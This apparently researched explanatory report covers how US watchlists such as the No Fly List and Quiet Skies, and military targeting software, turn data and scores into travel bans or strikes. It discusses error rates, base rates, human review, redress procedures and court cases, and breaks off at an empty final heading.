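# Algorithmic scores in travel blacklists and drone strikes: error, human review and accountability

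## How a score becomes a travel ban or a strike

Many governments keep lists of people they consider dangerous. A watchlist lists people whom officials want to stop, search, question or keep off aircraft. A target list contains people or places that a military has approved, or proposes, for attack. Software now helps with both, sometimes only by matching names and sometimes by giving each person a score, a number showing how closely their data resemble those of people already labelled as threats.

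On 2 January 2005 Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, went to the United Airlines counter in San Francisco to fly to a conference in Hawaii. Airline staff called the police because her name was on the No Fly List, the US watchlist of people barred from boarding. The police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours, and she did not fly that day. Government lawyers conceded at trial that she was no threat, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014). The Nation's *After an FBI Agent Checked the Wrong Box* reported that an FBI agent had misunderstood a form and checked the wrong boxes.

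Armies rarely publish inside accounts of how a person gets onto a target list, so the example here is fictional. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, bases its story on kinds of software that militaries already use. A 30-year-old man called Christo carries his phone into an area that an army is watching. Software intercepts a text message and translates it, and the analyst on duty cannot read the dialect to check the translation. A second program combines his call records, social media contacts and camera sightings into a risk score from 1 to 10. He scores seven, the cut-off for being classed as a member of the enemy force. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. Command signs off and sends a surveillance drone, and soon afterwards the analyst recommends a strike.

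### From data to action

Ibrahim and Christo went through much the same steps, though only Christo's included a score. The first step is collecting data. US airlines must ask each passenger for a full name, date of birth and gender. They send these, along with any passport and itinerary details they have, to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which handles airport security. Militaries collect what data they can intercept. According to The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary*, which draws on leaked US documents, American intelligence agencies track people mainly through their phones, and a drone carrying a fake cell tower can force a phone to connect and reveal its location.

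Someone then has to decide who counts as a threat, and that decision is the label. For the No Fly List, the label is more or less the listing itself, for which an agency nominates a person. Software that learns from data learns what to look for from past examples labeled "terrorist" or "fighter", and a mistake in those labels can distort the scores of people whom no official has ever examined.

A threshold turns a score into a yes or a no, and human judgement has thresholds too. The standard for the No Fly List is "reasonable suspicion". Sageman (2015), a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, gave evidence for people who had sued over their listing. In *Declaration of Marc Sageman in Opposition to Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*, he pointed out that this standard is so low that an official can follow it faithfully and still list someone who probably does not meet the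 criteria.

Human review comes next, at least on paper. In *Declaration of John Giacalone*, the FBI's answer to Sageman, the head of its National Security Branch, Giacalone (2015), said that a separate team at the Terrorist Screening Center, which keeps the US watchlist, checks every No Fly nomination. Military review has more steps. In NATO doctrine, as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* describes it, staff find a possible target, build a file on it, test the intelligence, and check that the target is lawful before they nominate it. Whoever fires must then confirm that the person in view is the one on the list. How many errors these checks catch depends on the reviewer's time and independence, and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

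TSA puts a travel ban into effect through the "boarding pass printing result" it sends to the airline. Airlines used to check passengers against the lists themselves, until TSA's *Secure Flight Program* (2008), a federal rule, moved the job to the agency. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) uses the term "inhibited status" for a person to whom the airline may not issue a boarding pass. The clerk at the counter sees the result but usually not the reasons.

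Correcting errors is the last step in the process and the weakest. A US citizen or permanent resident whom the No Fly List keeps off a flight can challenge the listing through a procedure called redress. The Terrorist Screening Center reviews the file, the head of TSA or a deputy makes the final decision, and the traveller may then go to court. Sageman doubted that the system corrects its errors unless someone challenges them. In his years of reading the government's daily threat reports, he saw many accusations and few retractions, and he thought the FBI rewarded agents for making accusations. Giacalone denied that any such incentive exists and argued that false listings waste the bureau's resources. Neither man gave figures. After a strike, a military can assess what it hit, but the people it killed can no longer seek redress.

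### Scores, rules and human predictions

The middle of the chain, where a person becomes a suspect, can work in very different ways.

The No Fly List relies on human prediction, with an analyst reading a file and judging whether the person is dangerous. Government lawyers called these "predictive judgments", while Giacalone described a listing as a judgement that someone poses a threat now, not a forecast. He also rejected using a statistical model, because terrorists hide their activities and the reliable data that a model needs do not exist.

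A rule-based system flags people who match criteria that humans wrote. A hypothetical rule might flag every traveller who paid cash for a one-way ticket and changed planes in a certain city. Such a rule may be foolish, but anyone with access to it can read it and challenge it.

To produce a learned score, software receives records of people whom somebody has labelled as threats, usually along with records of other people, and works out for itself which combinations of features separate the groups. It then scores new people by the same combinations. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe how military software can propose a person as a target because the pattern of his daily life correlates with that of other suspects. Because the comparison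 is with suspects, a close resemblance means little if the original suspicions were poorly founded.

The best-documented cases differ in whether they rely on rules, machine learning or human analysts. Quiet Skies, a US programme that chose air travellers for extra attention, used rules, as does European passenger screening. SKYNET, a US National Security Agency project on Pakistani phone data, and Lavender, the Israeli army's system for scoring people in Gaza, used machine learning. So does the Pentagon's Maven, which began by recognising objects in drone video. In signature strikes, US drones attacked people of unknown identity because human analysts judged that their behaviour fitted a pattern.

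Any software used in these cases is a decision-support system, meaning that it proposes or ranks people or targets and a human formally decides. By contrast, an autonomous weapon, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the term, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Sensors trigger the attack when something matches a general target profile, such as the heat signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts landmines as autonomous weapons, so a weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence to meet the definition. The paper expressly excludes decision-support tools from its analysis.

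An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it. When decision-support software makes the same mistake, Blanchard and Bruun observe, harm follows only if a human believes the output and acts on it. That is a safeguard when the human has the time and means to disagree, but it is close to a formality when each person's case gets three minutes. The same weapon can also work with or without a human decision. In the US Patriot missile system's manual mode, an operator decides to engage, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. Sari (2026) blurs the distinction further, arguing that even with a truly autonomous weapon, people have already narrowed the possible targets by operational and legal criteria, so the machine never does all the selecting.

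### How often a flag is wrong

Four quantities describe the errors of any such system, whether the flag comes from software or from an analyst.

- The false positive rate is the share of all innocent people whom the system wrongly flags.
- The miss rate is the share of all real threats whom it fails to flag.
- The base rate is the share of the whole screened population who are real threats.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are real threats.

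$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real threats flagged}}{\text{real threats flagged} + \text{innocent people flagged}}$$

With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false positive rate *f*, this becomes

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

When real threats are rare, a system with a false positive rate of 1% can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000,000 travellers include 100 real threats. The system catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent, which would be very good performance for any prediction of human behaviour. It flags 90 threats and 9,999 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are threats, is 90 / (90 + 9,999), or about 0.9%, which is roughly one in 112. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

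Sageman presented nearly the same calculation to the court, assuming a tool that catches every terrorist, and also got a precision just under 1%. He explained that people tend to get this wrong because they ignore the base rate, and illustrated the mistake with a puzzle from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The chance that it was blue is 41%, though most people say 80%. Out of every 100 cabs, the witness would mistake 17 green ones for blue and correctly identify only 12 blue ones.

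Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the figures in all three rows are invented.

| Threshold | Real threats caught (of 100) | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher | 50 | about 1,000 (0.1%) | 4.8% |
| As above | 90 | 9,999 (1%) | 0.9% |
| Lower | 99 | 49,995 (5%) | 0.2% |

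Lowering the threshold from the middle row to the bottom one catches nine more threats and flags 39,996 more innocent people, about 4,400 for each extra threat. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged, so the software cannot determine where the threshold belongs. A government might reasonably accept the lower threshold if a flag means a second look at a suitcase. If a flag means a missile, the same change would lead to a massacre.

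Giacalone raised a serious objection to this kind of arithmetic. He wrote that the government starts with people it has already identified as known or suspected terrorists, a much smaller group than the general population. The size of the group greatly affects precision. If the same 100 threats were in a pool of 10,000 people and the other rates stayed the same, the system would flag 90 threats and 99 innocent people, for a precision of about 48%.

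The other rates probably would not stay unchanged in the smaller pool. The innocent people in it were included because they already look suspicious, so they are harder to tell apart from the threats, and a 1% false positive rate is much less believable. Sageman had tested something close to this for the US Air Force by comparing more than 300 people who had carried out political violence in France and England with peers who had come under suspicion but had not carried out any. He found no behaviour that reliably predicted who would attack, apart from acts in the last day or two beforehand, such as acquiring explosives. This was a single exploratory study based mainly on trial transcripts, but he knew of no government test of the No Fly criteria against any comparison group.

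On real lists, unlike in the invented example, people's true status is unknown. If officials keep a woman off a plane and she then harms nobody, that doesn't show the ban was a mistake, because it may have stopped her. Giacalone argued similarly that no predictive model could account for the attacks that the list itself deters. A man killed in a strike can never show that he would have hurt no one. Missed attackers, however, make the news. Sageman could name two who had not been on the No Fly List: the man who tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his underwear and the elder of the Boston Marathon bombers. Such publicity pushes only towards a lower threshold. The records that might show that people were wrongly listed or targeted are mostly secret. Ibrahim sued in January 2006 and got her trial in December 2013. The judge upheld the government's claim of state secrets over nearly all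 the classified documents in dispute, and he asked the press and the public to leave the courtroom at least ten times during the one-week trial.

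## The US terrorist watchlist and the No Fly List

The No Fly List, which kept Rahinah Ibrahim off her flight, is a small part of the US government's consolidated terrorist watchlist, the Terrorist Screening Dataset. The government has kept this watchlist since 2003, and the FBI's Threat Screening Center (called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025) manages it. Most people on the watchlist may still fly, though many of them face extra searches.

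Listing someone is a prediction made by people, not by a formula. Software mainly matches names and identities afterwards, when someone books a flight, applies for a visa or shows a passport at the border.

### How a person gets onto the list

Watchlisting starts with a nomination, usually from the FBI or an intelligence agency. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), an FBI agent who opened an international terrorism investigation had to nominate its subject, even if the investigation was only preliminary. The purpose of a preliminary investigation was to find out whether the person had any link to terrorism. Opening a case was therefore the decisive step for many people, and it came before anyone had reached a conclusion about them.

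Several offices then reviewed the nomination. A headquarters unit checked that it was complete and accurate. The National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the government's classified database on international terrorism suspects, made its own check, and the Screening Center did a final review. Each office had 24 hours to process an error-free nomination. Purely domestic cases skipped the Counterterrorism Center. The process is much the same today, and the Screening Center makes the final decision on whether to accept a name.

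The standard for watchlisting someone is "reasonable suspicion". Officials need specific facts that, together with rational inferences from them, reasonably support the view that the person is known or suspected to be engaged in terrorism, preparing for it or helping it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List*, the executive branch, not Congress, set this standard, adopting it as internal policy. The record must also hold enough identifying data for a screener to tell the person from someone else. Nominators may consider race, religion or national origin if it is not the only ground. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, by critics who had already attacked the watchlists in a report for the Brennan Center, calls that safeguard meaningless because a single additional factor satisfies it.

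The Screening Center sorts the people it adds to the watchlist into subsets and sends each subset to the agencies that need it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described these subsets in *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025).

| Subset | Who is on it | What it can mean for Americans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Fly List | People who meet the reasonable-suspicion standard and at least one of four threat criteria | No flights to, from, within or over the United States |
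| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further criteria that the government keeps secret | Extra airport screening, and perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the Selectee criteria | The same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Everyone else who meets the standard | For permanent residents, possible refusal of citizenship or entry |
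| Exceptions | People who do not meet the standard but have a connection to someone who does | Loss of benefits such as fast-track screening, or stricter immigration checks for permanent residents |

The four No Fly criteria appear in the D.C. Circuit's *Khalid v. Blanche* (2026), a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington. The person must pose a threat of

- terrorism against an aircraft, or a threat to civil aviation security;
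- domestic terrorism against the US homeland;
- international terrorism against US government facilities abroad, such as embassies, bases and ships, or the people who work there; or
- any violent act of terrorism that the person is "operationally capable" of carrying out.

The fourth criterion does not require a threat to aircraft, so someone whom officials suspect of planning a shooting can lose the right to fly even if nobody thinks they would harm a plane.

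A federal judge wrote in 2014 that the reasonable-suspicion standard had a secret exception, and the government claimed that the nature of the exception was a state secret. It is not publicly known whether this exception is the same as GAO's "exceptions" subset.

Officials have also set the criteria aside. After a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, the government ordered the Counterterrorism Center and the Screening Center to move a number of people onto the No Fly List, even though it had no information that some of them were personally involved in terrorism. The Congressional Research Service reported that officials needed more than two years to review all of these upgrades. In 2014 the inspector general still doubted that they had returned every record to its proper status.

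After a passenger books a flight, TSA's Secure Flight program compares the passenger's details with the lists, then with a "Cleared List" of people who have already proved that they are not the person listed. TSA staff review the remaining possible matches by hand and may call the Screening Center. Separately, TSA and the border agency use automated rules to pick out travellers who are not on any list.

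### How many people are on it

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, reported in January 2025 that about 1.1 million people were on the watchlist. Fewer than 6,000 of them were US persons, a term that covers citizens, nationals and permanent residents. Press reports in the mid-2010s put the No Fly List at over 80,000 people.

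Other counts differ. The Screening Center estimated 400,000 people in September 2008, and an official in The Intercept's *Watch Commander* (2014) put the number at about 700,000 for November 2013. CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* later reported nearly twice the Board's total. Part of the gap may come from counting records instead of people, since one person can have a separate record for each alias. In 2008 the average was just over two records per person. But CBS described its figure as a count of people, and the Screening Center does not publish the number.

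Far more people suspect they are on the list than are actually on it. The Board found that only about 2% of people who ask for redress match a watchlist record. In 2022, 370 people complained of being listed, and officials matched nine of them to a record. Most bad experiences at airports have more ordinary causes, such as random selection. But because the government generally neither confirms nor denies that a person is listed, the other 361 may have no way to be sure.

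### Wrong people and old records

Some errors come from matching a person to someone else's record. The Board reported that 40% of the people whom a first check flags as possible matches turn out to be somebody else, so that check has a precision of 60%. This figure measures only whether the screener has the right person, not whether the person on record is dangerous. A second check clears those who were wrongly matched, but in the meantime an officer may search or detain them at a border or during a traffic stop.

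Ibrahim's case was a different kind of error, because the matching worked but the listing itself was a mistake. The court found that the FBI agent who had checked the wrong boxes on her nomination form did not learn of his mistake until lawyers questioned him under oath in September 2013, almost nine years later. A chain of reviewers is bad at catching this kind of mistake, because a reviewer who checks a form for gaps and inconsistencies will pass one that is complete and consistent but wrong.

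The most quoted figure for errors on the watchlist is 35%, from the inspector general's 2009 audit. The American Civil Liberties Union's press release *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* presented it as a possible error rate for the whole list and concluded that "hundreds of thousands of people" were probably being wrongly identified as terrorists.

The auditors examined only the 68,669 identities that the FBI had supplied to the watchlist. About 24,000 of these (35%) were tied to FBI cases whose classification was outdated or unrelated to terrorism. In a sample of these records, the auditors found many people whom the FBI had properly listed at first but should have removed when it closed their cases. One former subject stayed on the list for nearly five years after the case closed.

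The 35% figure mostly reflects outdated paperwork, in about 6% of the watchlist's records at the time. The ACLU's conclusion that hundreds of thousands were affected depends on counting the list's 1.1 million records instead of the roughly 400,000 people on it. Even a 35% error rate across the whole list would mean 140,000 people. But the true error rate could also be higher than 35%. The remaining 65% had a current terrorism case behind them, which for some meant only that an agent was still trying to find out whether there was anything to investigate.

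Other findings in the audit got less attention but seem to reveal more about how the system behaved, although they are mixed.

In 32 of 216 sampled terrorism investigations, agents had failed to nominate a subject as policy required, and people with matching names had tried to cross the border in the meantime. In 72% of the closed cases where a removal was due, the FBI removed the person late, and in 8% it had not removed the person at all. One FBI division had been sending names directly to the Counterterrorism Center without the required headquarters review. Many of these nominations gave little or no explanation of why the person might have a link to terrorism, and the division had no process for removing the names later.

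The FBI had improved by 2014, when a follow-up audit by the inspector general found no missing nominations among the subjects of terrorism investigations, according to Courthouse News. But for people who were not under investigation, the FBI still typically took 44 business days to add a name and about 78 days to remove one. The Oversight Board similarly reported in 2025 that the government prioritizes acquiring new information over reviewing old information that may no longer be accurate.

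Agents may also use the list to pressure people. Several Muslim men sued FBI agents, saying the agents had used the No Fly List to punish them for refusing to spy on their communities. They lost on appeal. Dawn's *Muslim men on No Fly List lose appeal* reported that Judge Lynch nonetheless faulted the agents for pressing the men to become informants by "falsely and in bad faith accusing them of terrorism". The case ended before trial, so no court has tested the men's account against the agents'.

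### What a listed American can find out

Until 2015, a traveller whom an airline had turned away could learn almost nothing about whether they were on a list. They could complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). The Screening Center would then review the record, and the traveller would get a letter saying that the review was complete, which neither confirmed nor denied that they were on any list. An appeals court could then review the file, but in private and without the traveller, who would still learn nothing useful about the outcome and could find out only by buying another ticket and trying to board.

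A group of Americans challenged this procedure in *Latif v. Holder*. In June 2014 a federal district court in Oregon held that it violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, broadly the right to notice and a fair chance to respond before the government takes away a liberty. The government rewrote the procedure the next year.

A US person denied boarding because of the No Fly List can apply to DHS TRIP, which now tells him by letter whether he is on the list. If he is on it and asks for more information, a second letter names the criterion he was listed under and, where the government thinks it possible, gives an unclassified summary of the reasons. He may respond and submit evidence. If the Screening Center still wants to keep him on the list, the head of TSA decides the case or sends it back for more information.

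All of this happens after a person has been listed without notice or a hearing. Americans on the Selectee List or elsewhere on the watchlist still get no confirmation, and neither do foreigners, who make up more than 99% of the people listed. The FBI also instructs local police not to tell a stopped driver that he may be on the list. The government argues that disclosure could reveal its sources and lead a real suspect to change his habits or destroy evidence. That argument is fair for someone who does not know he is being watched, but weaker for someone whom officers have taken aside at every airport for years.

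GAO found that between December 2021 and September 2023, US persons sent DHS TRIP roughly 20,000 redress inquiries, 289 of which concerned the watchlist. In 21 of those 289 cases, officials had confused the traveller with someone else. The other 268 people were on the list. The government removed 88 of them, moved nine to a less restrictive subset and changed nothing for 171.

About a third of the listed Americans who complained came off the list. That share isn't the watchlist's error rate, because people with a good case may be more likely to complain, and some removals may reflect new information rather than an old mistake. But the Screening Center is supposed to review every US person on the list twice a year. If those reviews worked well, officials should seldom learn from a complaint that someone no longer belongs on the list.

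In a restricted report of March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies. The agencies accepted all of them and had carried out one by August 2025, when GAO published a public version of the report. GAO recommended that the Counterterrorism Center start reviewing its own nominations of US persons every year and set deadlines for removing or correcting their records. It recommended that the Screening Center monitor whether it carries out its twice-yearly reviews on time. It also recommended that the agencies agree on overall time limits for redress, including for No Fly appeals, which had none.

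Very few people reach the later stages of the redress process. Nine US persons asked for the reasons behind their No Fly listing during the period GAO studied. One was moved to a less restrictive list, and the other eight were still waiting when the period ended. One person appealed to the head of TSA and lost.

### The dispute over prediction

The Oregon case continued after the procedure was revised. Some plaintiffs were still on the No Fly List, and in 2015 they challenged the criteria as well as the procedure. The government's phrase "predictive judgments" and the opposing declarations of Giacalone and Sageman date from this stage of the case.

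The ACLU's experts argued that the government had never validated its predictions and had no error rate for them. Giacalone answered that the data for a reliable statistical model do not exist.

Giacalone's answer is a good reason not to replace the analysts with a model, but it is much weaker evidence that the analysts are accurate. There is too little data to build a model, and for the same reason the analysts get too little feedback on their own judgements. The FBI could still have run some tests. It could have given the same files to two teams working separately and counted how often they agreed, which does not require knowing who would have attacked. It could also have followed up people it had taken off the list. Neither test would prove that the predictions were right, but a low rate of agreement would be strong evidence that many were wrong.

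The courts did not require any such test. The Oregon case continued as *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled for the government on both the criteria and the procedure. According to the ACLU, the four remaining plaintiffs, all US citizens, had been unable to fly for more than nine years and had never been charged with a crime.

### Lawsuits since 2019

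A challenge to the watchlist as a whole briefly succeeded. In *Elhady*, in September 2019, a federal judge in Virginia ruled for a group of US citizens who complained of long detentions and searches at the border, holding that the watchlist's safeguards against error were inadequate. In March 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, unanimously reversed the decision and ordered the judge to rule for the government, as Israel Hayom's *Appeals court upholds constitutionality of terror watchlist* (2021) reported. The appeals judges reasoned that delays and extra searches did not take away a liberty that the due process clause protects. People on the wider watchlist are in a weaker legal position than people on the No Fly List, because courts have taken the loss of air travel more seriously.

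Plaintiffs have had more success in establishing that they may sue at all. The government has often removed plaintiffs from the list during their lawsuits. When the Screening Center's redress office learns that a redress applicant is suing, it routinely gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any update that might affect the person's status. This review may well correct a mistake, but removing the plaintiff also allowed the government to argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

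In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court restricted the government's argument that removing someone from the No Fly List makes their lawsuit moot. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, learned in 2010 that he was on the list. The government removed him in 2016, while his suit was under way, and promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The justices unanimously held that this did not make the case moot, because the promise did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again.

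The *Fikre* ruling has already helped another plaintiff, Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran from Oklahoma. Long had lost his No Fly claims when the government removed him from the list, but the Fourth Circuit (2025) revived them in August 2025 because of *Fikre*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Air Force Veteran’s Suit Over Watchlist Status Revived on Appeal* (2025), the court also let him challenge his place on the wider watchlist, because he said it had led to the loss of the TSA credentials he needed to work as a truck driver. Neither ruling decided whether Long or Fikre had ever belonged on a list.

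The 2026 rulings went the other way. Saad Bin Khalid, a US citizen of Pakistani descent, had gone through extra searches and long interviews on trips to the United States since 2012. In 2019 an airline refused to board him in Pakistan. He applied for redress, learned that he was on the No Fly List and asked why. The head of TSA kept him on it, stating that he met the fourth criterion, which covers violent acts that a person is capable of carrying out. Khalid sued over both lists. Only an appeals court may set aside an order of the head of TSA, so his No Fly claim went to the D.C. Circuit. His watchlist claim belonged in a district court because the Screening Center alone controls that list.

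On 14 April 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled on both Khalid's watchlist claim and his challenge to the No Fly order. Two of the three judges held that the district court could not hear the watchlist claim, because a win there would automatically take Khalid off the No Fly List too, undoing an order that only the appeals court may undo. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented. In the companion case, *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026), she wrote for all three judges, who dismissed part of his challenge to the No Fly order and rejected the rest. The judges described the test as whether the order is arbitrary or lacks "substantial evidence". A court reviewing such an order does not decide afresh whether the traveller is dangerous.

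Under the two rulings, the appeals court can review Khalid's No Fly order but has no power over the Screening Center, so even if he won there, the watchlist entry on which his No Fly listing depends would remain. The district court could deal with that entry, but not while the No Fly order stands. Someone on the Selectee List, who has no TSA order in the way, may therefore find it easier to challenge a watchlist entry than someone on the No Fly List. The travel-rights website Papers, Please! concluded in *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on “no-fly” list* (2026) that the judges had denied him any meaningful review.

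Courts have not awarded damages or ordered anyone disciplined in these cases. Relatives who sued over target lists after US drone strikes have had even less success.

### The Oversight Board after January 2025

For people on the wider watchlist, who get no reasons and have little chance in court, outside inspection may matter more than redress. The Board's report of 23 January 2025 was the fullest inspection yet. The Board recommended regular reviews of old records and closer study of whether adding information in a person's favour makes the list more accurate. It also wanted the government to tell Americans on the Selectee List of their status if officers had repeatedly taken them aside and they had complained, and to consider letting lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence.

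Just Security objected that the Board did not examine whether the watchlist prevents attacks. The Board also could not publish everything it found, because the agencies withheld permission for some details, including kinds of information they had let it publish before.

Within days of the report, President Trump dismissed all the Board's Democratic members. That left one member on the five-seat Board, which needs three for a quorum and so could not issue another report of this kind. Just Security described the Board as effectively shut down and predicted that any new members would work under the threat of dismissal. GAO can still review the watchlist for Congress. It has since examined how state and local police use the list and found that the FBI needed to determine whether police were consistently reporting their encounters with listed people.

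## Quiet Skies and automated risk rules for travellers to the United States

A watchlist covers only people whom an agency has already nominated. To find dangerous travellers who are not on one, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses the Automated Targeting System, a rule-based system more than twenty years old, to compare travel data with patterns that its officers consider suspicious. TSA used the same kind of rules for Quiet Skies, the programme that sent air marshals to follow passengers on domestic flights.

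### The Automated Targeting System

The *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), published by CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), lists the data the system uses. The system holds the Passenger Name Records that CBP collects, which are airlines' booking files for each reservation. It keeps copies of records of border crossings, visa applications, foreign students, immigration arrests and customs seizures, as well as the terrorist watchlist and the Social Security Administration's file of people who have died. It can also search Interpol data and the holdings of commercial data brokers without storing them.

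CBP writes the rules from its officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, past cases and raw intelligence. Some rules are uniform, while individual users define others for a particular operation or place. Before a traveller lands or leaves, the system compares that person's data with the rules, the watchlist and police databases. An officer then reviews each match to confirm that the traveller is still of interest, and decides whether to inspect. A person can match a rule without any criminal record or earlier suspicion.

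The system scores cargo and vehicles but not travellers. In some places it automatically holds a shipment whose score passes a threshold, whereas a person either matches a rule or doesn't. One advantage of rules is that the officer can in principle see which pattern the person fits. Whoever writes the rule still sets a threshold by making the pattern broad or narrow. DHS's statement that it does not score travellers also covers only this system. The privacy group EPIC's page *Automated Targeting System* describes TSA as scoring air travellers with the data it collects for Secure Flight. By 2017 CBP had extended its own risk assessments to that data, which includes passengers on domestic flights.

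An inspection can include a search of the traveller's phone. Officers may store the phone's contents in the system for use in later checks, according to Just Security's *DHS Must Evaluate and Overhaul its Flawed Automated Systems*, which summarises a Brennan Center report. The system also uses the watchlist, so outdated watchlist records can lead to an inspection that adds more data about the same person.

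Just Security's main complaint was that DHS had never published a test of whether the system works, although GAO and the department's inspector general had urged it to measure results. CBP is better placed to run such a test than the FBI is with the No Fly List, at least for smuggling, because an inspection either finds drugs or does not. By inspecting flagged travellers and a random sample of unflagged ones, CBP could estimate the share of flagged travellers who are smuggling and the share of smugglers the rules fail to flag. The test would be nearly useless for terrorism, because there are too few terrorists for even a large sample to contain one.

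### Where machine learning comes in

People write all the traveller rules that DHS describes. Machine-learning models are used alongside these rules, but there is little public information about the models.

In 2018 DHS paid for a prototype that would add automated machine learning to GTAS, a related CBP system that the agency gives to other countries for free. The department's reason, quoted in Biometric Update, was that specialists built predictive models so slowly that a model might be out of date by the time they finished it. CBP also uses historical data in the Automated Targeting System for "predictive threat modeling" when it has only a general warning. Just Security found almost nothing public about what these models look like or how officers use them.

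DHS's latest AI inventory, released on 28 January 2026, lists 238 uses. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), 83 of these belong to CBP. The department rated 35 of its law-enforcement uses as high-impact, meaning their output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. The law-enforcement entries include a Passport Anomaly Model and a social media tool for checking travellers.

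The entry for the social media tool, DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, is more informative than most. CBP bought the tool from a vendor and has used it since 1 January 2025. It uses language and image recognition to find a traveller's accounts, along with phone numbers and email addresses that CBP did not know about. An analyst checks the possible matches and compares them with government records. CBP states that it never acts on the output alone. But a year after the tool went into use, the inventory still listed its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and operator training as "in-progress".

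FedScoop reported that in a later revision DHS deleted all the risk-management entries for at least one high-impact tool, though those entries had only ever read "in-progress". DHS has also treated human review as a reason to apply fewer safeguards. In an earlier inventory it classed some tools as not affecting rights because a person checks the output. Just Security objected that automation bias weakens that check. Human review can justify lighter rules only if reviewers catch errors, which the missing tests would have to measure.

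The inventory also omits classified and sensitive uses. According to Lawfare, records that campaigners obtained in court, covering the period up to about May 2024, showed roughly 75 AI systems at CBP, 62 of them active. CBP's public page now lists about 60. The similarity of these figures suggests that CBP is not hiding dozens of ordinary tools, but it could still be using a learned model in its classified targeting work.

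### Quiet Skies and Silent Partner

TSA began Quiet Skies in 2012 to give extra screening to passengers it did not know but thought might pose a higher risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*. A linked set of rules, Silent Partner, flagged passengers on flights to the United States, and Quiet Skies used some of the same rules to flag them again on later flights, including domestic ones. Both sets of rules were based on travel patterns and intelligence, and the people they flagged were not in any terrorist database.

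At first a flag led to a more thorough search at the checkpoint. In 2018 TSA also began having air marshals watch flagged passengers in the airport and on the plane. The public learned of this from press reports that July. The Boston Globe reported that a passenger stayed on the list for up to 90 days or three monitored trips, whichever came first. Techdirt's *TSA Oversight Says Agency's Suspicionless Surveillance Program Is Worthless* put the number of people followed at about 5,000 a year.

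The marshals filled in a checklist of behaviour that, according to the travel website The Points Guy, covered staring, touching one's face, going to the toilet and whether a passenger's Adam's apple jumped. Nearly everyone does some of these things on a flight. Behaviour that is as common among innocent passengers as among attackers cannot raise the precision of the original flag.

In a defence quoted by the campaign group Judicial Watch, TSA said that DHS's privacy, civil rights and legal offices closely supervised the rules. Those offices supervised how the rules were worded, but not whether they flagged the right passengers. Passengers could not contest their flags because TSA never disclosed them.

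DHS's inspector general audited the programme in November 2020. The auditors found that TSA had set no performance goals or measures, did not always follow its own guidance and had no central office to manage the passenger data. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that marshals had kept monitoring some fliers after TSA no longer considered them a risk. In fiscal years 2015 to 2019, the programme led to one passenger being refused travel. TSA accepted the inspector general's two recommendations but disputed the finding that it had broken its own guidelines.

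### The end of Quiet Skies

On 5 June 2025 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, ended Quiet Skies. Her department said in a press release, reported in The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*, that the programme cost $200 million a year and had not stopped a single terrorist attack.

The cost figure is hard to check. If marshals still followed about 5,000 people a year, it works out to roughly $40,000 per person. Judicial Watch had earlier put the cost of the programme's first six years at about $1.2 million. Most of those years came before the marshals joined, so the cost of their time may explain much of the gap.

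As far as anyone knows, Quiet Skies stopped no attack in thirteen years. This is weaker evidence against the programme than it sounds, because attacks on US flights are so rare that a well-designed programme could also have stopped none in that time. The inspector general made the stronger criticism that TSA had chosen no other measure of success, such as how often a flag led marshals to something that justified an investigation. TSA therefore had almost no evidence with which to defend the programme.

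### Whether the flags were political

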